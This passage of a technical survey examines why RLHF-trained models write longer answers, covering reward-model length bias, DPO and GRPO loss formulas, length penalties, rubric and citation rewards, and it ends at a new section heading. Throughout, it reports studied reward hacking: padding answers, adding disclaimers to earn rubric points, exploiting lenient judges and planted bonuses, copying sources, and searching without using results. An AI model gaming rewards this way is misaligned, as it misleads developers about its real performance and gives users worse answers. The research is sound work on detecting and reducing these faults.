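Raters' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain why reward models favor length. Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet its reward model followed length most closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and gave the two answers nearly equal scores. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

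Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, had mixed results. On RLCD the correlation between length and reward barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Balancing succeeded on Stack, where the correlation also disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing. The policy trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. Upvotes apparently contained enough information about quality for a reward model to learn from even when length no longer predicted which answer was preferred. These were small models from 2023, and a stronger reward model might have learned more from the same WebGPT comparisons.

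### Longer answers without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It still has a reward, but an implicit one that comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

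Here *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the policy being trained and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the answer's *t*-th token. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than under the reference policy. Training widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

This method produced the doubling of length that Park and colleagues found on Anthropic's dialogue data. The doubling happened within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point and never improved, although the answers kept getting longer. With a length penalty in the objective, the win rate rose steadily.

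The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers the policy wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward fails outside its training data, much as a separate reward model does. But some of that correlation is probably built into the formula. When the policy writes the text, the average log-ratio at each token can't be negative, so the sum tends to grow with length whatever the policy has learned.

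Direct preference optimization sums its implicit reward over tokens, so answer length also affects training directly, as *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out. Suppose an update makes every token of a preferred answer 1% more likely. With *β* = 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 0.1 if the answer has 100 tokens and by 0.4 if it has 400, so the long answer has more influence on the policy. Likewise, training lowers the probability of long rejected answers more than that of short ones. The effect should therefore lengthen answers mainly when the preferred ones tend to be longer, as they are in most preference data.

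Dividing by the number of tokens removes the length advantage, and developers still do it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report from November, uses the average log-ratio instead of the sum for this reason. However, the average doesn't correspond to the RLHF objective, which requires the sum because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards can lengthen answers

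In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the reward model with a checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers still grew longer under this kind of reward, even though it cannot reflect any rater's preference for long answers.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained from a base model using answer checkers. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model and R1-Zero 500 competition mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, and incorrect answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that the model had learned to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the added length may come from a division in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used.

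GRPO samples a group of *G* answers to a question and gives each an advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. Leaving aside a cap on the size of updates, the policy moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

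where |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of answer *i* to question *q*. The policy is effectively optimizing the advantage divided by length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token in one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. The same division gives short right answers more credit per token than long right ones.

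These pressures partly offset each other. If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the totals cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as modest in GRPO for this reason, and as more serious in GSPO, a later variant. It predicts that answers will get longer when most samples are wrong and shorter when most are right. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a matching pattern with a simpler training method, where training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

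To test whether GRPO's formula itself lengthens answers, Liu and colleagues removed its division by answer length and its division by standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept lengthening after the reward levelled off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems, with no loss of accuracy. So some of the added length under GRPO accompanied real improvement, and some came from the formula.

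It's less clear how much this explains R1-Zero itself. The division should lengthen wrong answers more than right ones, but in R1-Zero both grew about eightfold. The comparison is rough because it omits answers that hit the length limit, many of which may have been wrong.

PPO's formula doesn't divide the loss by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did, and this mismatch predates GRPO. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed PPO with this division and also found that it favours longer answers when rewards are negative.

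GRPO sometimes makes answers shorter instead of longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO gradually stopped reasoning, and its answers shrank almost to nothing. When the reward also graded the reasoning, the answers got longer, and without a length penalty they grew out of control.

### Why a checker gives no reason to stop

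Even an unbiased algorithm gives a model no incentive to save tokens if the reward depends only on the final answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, model a problem that requires *K* successful steps, where each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*. If *K* is 3 and *p* is one half, the chance of finishing is 66% after 6 attempts, 98% after 12 and over 99.99% after 24. The last 12 attempts add less than two percentage points, but an answer checker doesn't penalize them.

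Zhai and colleagues present a theorem that no policy with a finite average length is optimal under such a reward. This is too strong, because a model that can detect when it has finished could stop at the third success, after six attempts on average, and always be right. The theorem requires a model that can't detect this, but the improved policy in the proof depends on how many steps have succeeded. The reward still doesn't favour stopping early, and a model that is unsure of its answer can only gain by checking again.

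### When longer reasoning is real work

The cost of long outputs is growing. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that average output length grows about 2.2-fold a year in ordinary models and fivefold in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

Zhai and colleagues tested how much of the working was necessary by cutting off correct solutions from four reasoning models after each step and making the model answer immediately. The models could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the benchmark. In six of eight cases, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the solutions. The redundant share was lower on the hardest competition problems, at 46% to 85%. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 19 steps on those problems, compared with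 1.6 on the easiest.

These figures overstate how much a model could safely omit. The measurement cuts each solution at the earliest point where the forced answer is right, so lucky guesses count, and the model couldn't identify that point while generating. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from the same partial solutions, the redundant share was only 31% to 60%.

Further reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped six models at many points in their reasoning and sampled 16 answers at each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below the peak. A larger share of reasoning after the peak didn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems,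 78.8% of the reasoning came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while on difficult science questions 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than it looks, because it is measured from the highest of many noisy measurements, which tends to be too high. If true accuracy were 50% throughout, the highest of 30 measurements of 16 answers each would typically be about 75%, and accuracy would appear to have fallen sharply when it had not changed. This would distort the results on science questions most if the models were often unsure of those answers.

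Simple comparisons of long and short solutions mislead in a similar way, because models write more on hard problems and also fail more often on them. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 got 93% right when its solutions ran to about 250 or 300 words, but only 44% in the longest tenth. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed most of this confounding by pairing solutions from the same model to the same question that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate on competition problems, practically no difference. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate.

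Wang and Reid also labelled what the extra tokens did, without knowing which solutions were correct. Restating and elaborating never distinguished the pairs in which the longer solution won from those in which it lost, but checking a result did, both in the DeepSeek family and in the independent models. This is the most useful distinction between padding and work in this research. However, the comparison only covers solutions that follow the same plan, so it leaves out those in which the extra length helps because the model abandons a bad plan and tries another.

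Length alone is poor evidence of effort. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained small models from scratch on the steps of a search algorithm. The models often wrote very long solutions to trivial problems and still failed.

### Penalties for long reasoning

The simplest remedy is to penalise each token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets 1 − *γ*|*o*|, where *γ* is a small penalty per token and |*o*| is the number of tokens. Suppose *γ* is 0.0001 and a model can solve a hard problem with 90% accuracy using 6,000 tokens or 60% accuracy using 2,000. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the longer solution and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the shorter one, so training favours the less accurate policy.

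Experiments show that training models to give shorter answers can reduce their accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that a larger length penalty shortened answers faster but also lowered training accuracy faster. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) includes results for DLER-R1-7B, a model trained to be brief. On two benchmarks where the original model was right about 90% of the time, the brief version gained 1.6 and 1.1 percentage points while using less than half the tokens. On two harder benchmarks, where the original was right 52% and 39% of the time, the brief version lost 2.9 and 3.8 points.

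The form of the penalty also matters. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several forms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first two result columns are averages over six benchmarks, and the last is for AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest.

| Reward | Length penalty | Accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 42.3% | 9,988 | 26.7% |
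| Final answer | On the whole solution | 42.6% | 5,146 | 29.8% |
| Final answer and steps | None | 45.7% | 6,613 | 32.5% |
| Final answer and steps | Fixed, per step | 42.7% | 2,930 | 25.2% |
| Final answer and steps | Adaptive | 46.5% | 4,367 | 34.0% |

Training without any length penalty cut the solutions by a third and made them more accurate, which means much of the original length was unnecessary. The adaptive penalty removed another third without reducing accuracy. The fixed penalty shortened solutions too much, and accuracy fell most on the contest problems, though a 30-problem contest is a noisy test.

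Other methods adjust the length penalty to the question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, warns that length penalties in GRPO can make accuracy collapse early in training. It describes a method that penalizes length only on questions the policy already answers well. That makes sense, but the developer has to estimate difficulty from the policy's success rate, which doesn't distinguish a question that needs long reasoning from one the policy can't solve at any length.

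A developer who mistakes useful reasoning for padding can lose the benefit of training. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6 while its reasoning grew from 7,626 to 10,481 tokens. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens. Reasoning shrank to 4,012 tokens and the score fell to 20.9, lower than before training. Because the penalty cut far more than the added length, the result doesn't show that every extra token was useful, but the suspicion of padding was at most partly right.

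### Locating the bias

The labels are biased before any training if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, which a developer can check by having people compare such pairs. The reward model is biased if its scores depend on length more than the raters' choices do, as seems to have happened with WebGPT. A developer can detect this by comparing how well length predicts the scores and the choices on the same answers. The training algorithm can introduce a bias even when every reward is correct, and a developer can find it by changing the loss while leaving the reward alone, as Liu and colleagues did.

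Correcting one of these problems leaves the others in place. Balanced preference data would not have removed the division by answer length from GRPO, and Dr. GRPO would optimise for a biased reward model's scores just as readily as for a checker's. A run that combines GRPO with a learned reward can have all three problems. Because a learned reward does not mark answers right or wrong, the division favours length in answers that score below their group's average.

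The two problems also differ in how hard they are to fix. Liu and colleagues removed the algorithm's bias by changing a few lines of code, without collecting new labels. The reward models trained on WebGPT could not be fixed as easily, because once length no longer predicted the raters' choices, the models could predict almost nothing.

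## Training runs with rubrics and citation rewards

A reward model has to infer what raters valued from their choices, and it may mistakenly reward length. With a rubric, the developer writes down the criteria, but models trained on rubrics also learn to write longer answers. In the medical and science runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers grew to between 1.6 and 4.1 times their original length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models padding answers with filler to meet criteria for completeness.

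### How extra items earn points

Most criteria in training rubrics describe something an answer should contain. If every criterion has a positive weight, the rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this share recall, because it measures how much of the desired content the answer includes rather than how much of the answer is worth reading.

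Suppose someone asks how to treat a mild sunburn. One answer has four sentences and another has twenty.

| Criterion | Weight | Four sentences | Twenty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the skin | 4 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a moisturizer | 2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends drinking water | 2 | Met | Met |
| Names three signs that call for a doctor | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests protective clothing for next time | 1 | Not met | Met |
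| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **1.0** |

If six sentences of a twenty-sentence answer about treating a burn meet all five criteria, the other fourteen can repeat the advice, go off topic, or even give harmful advice, such as putting butter on the burn, without lowering the score.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has criteria with negative points for faults like that. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion an answer meets, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. With a criterion worth −4 for recommending butter, the long answer's score would fall to 0.6. But someone has to anticipate that fault and write a criterion for it, and repetition still doesn't lower the score unless a criterion mentions it. Criteria that reward the presence of something make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight. In RubricHub, the collection of machine-written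 rubrics used in the training runs, they make up 90.2%.

### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. To separate these problems, researchers at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two different judges: a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

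Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent progress late in training was therefore false. On medical questions, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's scores kept climbing. The model's HealthBench score similarly rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6. When the researchers used the weak judge to train models with 14 and 32 billion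 parameters, the share of false credits again rose by about 25 points, so using a larger model didn't make up for a poor judge.

The share of false credits can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out. Both probably happened here, since the panel's scores had levelled off. Some of the false credits under the strong judge may be mistakes by the panel. When the researchers compared each judge with medical experts, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. The evidence against the weak judge is therefore much firmer than the evidence that the strong one was often wrong.

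The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the answer was only close to what the criterion required, and most of those answers just touched on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Such mistakes favour broad answers, because each topic an answer touches on gives a lenient judge another chance to award points.

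Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end and gave no such signal. Developers can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a bad rubric, because it measures the policy's behaviour only against that rubric.

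### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

An accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. The panel of three models compared answers to medical questions from the original model with answers from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

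| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model met more of the criteria that require including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those that require avoiding something (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Telling the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so adding that sentence is an easy way to earn points.

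The drop in factual correctness is less alarming than it looks, because much of it seems to come from answers making more claims. The instructions for judging without a rubric gave 5 points to an answer with one or two minor errors and 3 points to one with three or four, so an answer with three times as many claims will usually lose points even if each claim is as reliable as before. The researchers' own count of claims supports this explanation. As the model met more of the criteria for including things, its answers to a given question tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), so readers would still come across more errors, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01).

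The instructions also favoured short answers more directly, by requiring the judges to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No people compared the answers, and people often prefer the fuller of two answers when they see them side by side, so the result doesn't prove that patients would like the trained model less. It does rule out the explanation that the judges just liked long answers, because the same judges preferred the shorter ones once the rubric was removed.

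Even a careful author can write a rubric that is incomplete in this way. Listing the facts an answer should include is easy, but no one can list every way an answer might be misleading, repetitive or beside the point. The reward then has the same weakness as a teacher's bonus for test scores, because it depends only on what someone specified.

### Which shortcuts a model finds first

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding biases of their own. One judge graded each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, blessings, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter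 Qwen model on two sets of questions with each bonus in turn.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, but at very different times. The researchers compared these times with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. If half of the successful answers and 40% of the others contain a certain word, the ratio is 1.5. These are the results for questions that test instruction-following:

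| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking began earlier when the feature tended to accompany success, and three runs on health questions showed the same order. This is possibly because training on the genuine task makes such features more common, so the bonus has more chances to reinforce them. Six runs can't establish this, since the features also differ in other ways. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the model used the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

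Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Hacking sometimes did severe damage. On an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7 and a model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, but the three models that had learned to exploit a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

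The experiments did not include length as a feature, but it fits the description of a shortcut that a model should find early. Under a typical rubric, longer answers meet more criteria, so length is correlated with success from the first training step, and any language model can write more. This suggests why length in particular keeps coming back, which the formal definition of reward hacking couldn't explain. Confirming it would require repeating the experiments with a bonus for length.

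### Dropping criteria at random

A shortcut pays best if it works at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make shortcuts less dependable by hiding a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step:

$$R_S(y) = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} w_j\, s_j}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

Here *S* is the set of criteria that still count at this step, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge decides that answer *y* meets it and 0 if not. All the answers the policy samples for a question are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. If the criteria on warning signs and clothing drop out of the sunburn rubric, both answers score 1.0 and the long one loses its advantage for that step.

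The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and far more expensive judge, grade answers to questions from two other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
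|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the model's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all those to science questions reached the length limit. Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria missing, the score on ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research, fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping training near step 200 would have helped more than dropout did, but a developer would have needed a better judge or some other signal to recognize the peak.

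The method's mathematics suggests that it works poorly against length. Suppose one answer leads another by 5 points because of a single criterion, and each criterion has an even chance of dropping out. The lead will be 5 points half the time and zero the rest. If the lead comes from five criteria worth a point each, it will usually be 2 or 3 points. Both leads average 2.5 points, but their standard deviations are 2.5 and 1.1. Dropout therefore adds much more noise when an answer exploits one valuable criterion than when a padded answer gains a point on each of several. Yang and colleagues treat this reasoning as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

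The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria ask for roughly the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the model can still earn points for the same behaviour. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. This version did better than independent dropout in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the sampled answers did worse than leaving the rubric alone, with a late score of 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard. The researchers suspect that these were often the criteria the model was learning to game.

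### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Even with random dropout, the reward gives credit only for inclusion. Designers of factuality rewards face a similar problem. Suppose one report makes 10 claims, of which 9 are correct, and another makes 40, of which 24 are correct. If the reward counts correct claims, the second report scores higher, 24 to 9, despite its 16 errors. If it measures precision, the share of claims that are correct, the first scores higher, 90% to 60%, but a report with a single safe claim would score higher still.

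Ryu and colleagues describe several earlier ways of scoring claims. In 2023 Min and colleagues measured precision alone, as the share of an answer's individual facts that a reliable source supports. In 2025 Jhaveri and colleagues used a reward combining precision and recall to train models to write clinical notes. A note lost points for claims that the conversation with the patient didn't support and for leaving out claims that were in it. For video captions, Gao and colleagues gave reduced credit to accurate details that were missing from a reference caption and limited how much those details could add to the score.

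Ryu and colleagues brought precision into the rubric reward. A language model splits the answer into units of about a sentence, and a unit counts only if it is both correct and necessary. To be necessary, it must contribute enough to meeting the criteria. Units that address the same criterion share the credit for it, so repetition makes each of them less likely to qualify. If *P* is the share of units that count and *R* is the recall, the reward is

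$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A *β* above 1 gives more weight to recall. With *β* = 1, the four-sentence answer about sunburn has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its reward is 0.89. The long answer has perfect recall, but only six of its twenty sentences count, so its precision is 0.3 and its reward is 0.46.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions with this reward and several others. The last column shows how often each trained model beat the original model in comparisons that GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric.

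| Reward | Recall | Precision | Characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Precision and recall | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The rubric-only result repeats the Scale AI finding in a more extreme form. The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but they barely changed the outcome. A likely reason is that if all the sampled answers are padded, they all fail the criterion against padding, so GRPO has no difference to learn from.

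The precision reward kept most of the gain in coverage while cutting the length by more than half. But a reward for overall preference, in which a judge compared each new answer with one from the original model, won almost as often. Much of the improvement in win rate may therefore come from judging the whole answer rather than from the precision reward's formula. The precision reward preserved more coverage, with a recall of 32.5 against 27.5 for the preference reward.

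The win rates come from the same kind of instructions that favoured concise answers in the Scale AI experiment. The model trained on precision and recall still won 84.8% of comparisons when the instructions were worded differently, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt. However, no people judged the answers. A more basic limitation is that the rubric still defines what is necessary. If no criterion mentioned that some medicines make skin burn more easily, a correct warning about this would lower the precision of a sunburn answer, however useful it was to the reader.

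### Citation rewards for research agents

Research agents search for sources and write long reports with citations. Visitors to Search Arena gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. A reward that counted links would also credit irrelevant citations, which would teach an agent to add them. Recent designs mostly reward the quality of citations instead. Two measures of quality are citation precision, the share of citations that are relevant to their claims, and citation recall, the share of claims needing support that have it.

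Scoring citations can greatly affect a system's ranking. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, combines scores for rubric coverage, relevance, citation precision and citation recall. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compiles results in which the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.5 for coverage and 96.4 for relevance, but only 46.5 overall because it gave no citations. The benchmark gives developers a strong reason to add citations, but an agent can't raise its score just by adding more of them.

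DeepResearch Bench rates reports on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, but has no separate rating for brevity. Training with DEEPRUBRIC raised an agent's scores by 7.9 points for comprehensiveness, 5.8 for depth and 2.4 for readability. Completeness improved most, as it had in the medical runs, but readability didn't fall as conciseness had in those runs.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with rubrics that changed as the agent learned. At each step, a language model compared several of the agent's reports and proposed new criteria. Some of these penalized undesirable behaviors, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision because a copied sentence matches its source perfectly. OpenAI's summarization models had also learned to copy text in 2019, when labelers rewarded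 accuracy.

Search also made the criteria harder to satisfy with a passing mention. A specific criterion might name the benchmarks a report should mention, instead of just requiring it to discuss benchmarks. When a model wrote criteria without searching, 22% were specific, compared with more than half of those based on search results. Updating the criteria during training improved average scores by up to 2 points compared with keeping them fixed. But the system discards new criteria on which all the sampled reports score the same, so it can't correct a fault that all of them share.

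Shao and colleagues also continued one training run in two versions, one with a separate reward for citations and one without. The results were comparable, which they take as evidence that the rubrics caused the improvement. But the main run had used the citation reward for its first 650 steps, so the agent may already have learned to cite well before the comparison.

Zhu and colleagues built on this system. Their reward gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, citations 0.2, format 0.2 and the use of search tools 0.1. The citation part is

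$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,Q\,(0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n), \qquad n = \min\left(\frac{c}{6},\, 1\right)$$

where *F̄*<sub>1</sub> is the average balance of citation precision and recall over all the report's claims, *Q* measures whether the citations point to real search results and accompany meaningful claims, *d* measures how evenly they are spread, and *c* is the number of different sources cited.

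The last term is a small proxy for richness. If *Q* is 1, going from one source to six adds 0.067 to the citation reward and 0.013 to the total, while a seventh source adds nothing. The reward for search tools also stops growing after six calls. These caps limit how much reward the agent can gain by adding sources, but the bonus can still matter below them because GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation. Even 0.013 can become a strong signal when the sampled reports are otherwise equally good.

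A less obvious weakness of averaging over claims is that sentences needing no citation can raise the score. A factual claim without a citation scores 0, but a transition or summary that needs no citation scores 1. Suppose a report makes four claims and its sources only partly support each one. Every claim then has a recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and a score of 0.67. Adding four transitions raises the average to 0.83 without improving any citation. This follows from the formula and doesn't mean that the trained agent learned to add transitions.

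Zhu and colleagues' rubrics caught false statements better than rubrics written in the usual way. The researchers gathered evidence on a topic before writing the question or its criteria, so the judge could check facts against particular documents. To test the rubrics, they changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original report scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs with their rubrics, compared with 86.8% with rubrics that a model wrote from the question and search results. An agent has less to gain from a confident false claim under such a rubric, at least where a criterion covers the fact.

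A citation that supports its claim doesn't show that the agent used the source, because the agent may have answered from memory and found a matching page afterwards. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes the required searches but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. In the paper's method, the agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, give the identifiers of the ones it used. It earns +1 for a valid and consistent statement and −1 otherwise. These scores are averaged over the steps, so further citations don't add to the reward.

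A second reward tests whether the statement depends on the evidence. The system replaces the cited text with something unrelated and rewards the agent by how much its probability of calling the results helpful falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.85 gives only 0.05. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the system instead inserts a passage that seems relevant and rewards the agent for becoming more likely to call them helpful. A third reward depends at first on whether the cited evidence supports the final answer and shifts towards correctness as training continues.

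The agent answered more questions correctly than a comparable one trained only on format and correctness. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, a language model accepted 67.2% of its answers, compared with 61.7% for the other agent. Removing the reward for support from the cited evidence made training unstable. But the inserted passages only have to seem relevant and may be false, so the second reward could teach an agent to rely on plausible text. This reward also tests the agent's assessment of the evidence rather than the answer, which could still come from memory. The questions have short answers that a developer can check, whereas a long report contains many claims with no answer key.

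## Tests of methods for removing the bias

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long or heavily formatted answers can change the preference data, the reward model's design, scores or internal activations, or the policy's training objective. Most of these corrections weaken the link between these features and the reward. Far fewer studies show that the resulting policy writes better answers, and some show that it writes worse ones.

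### Changing the preference data

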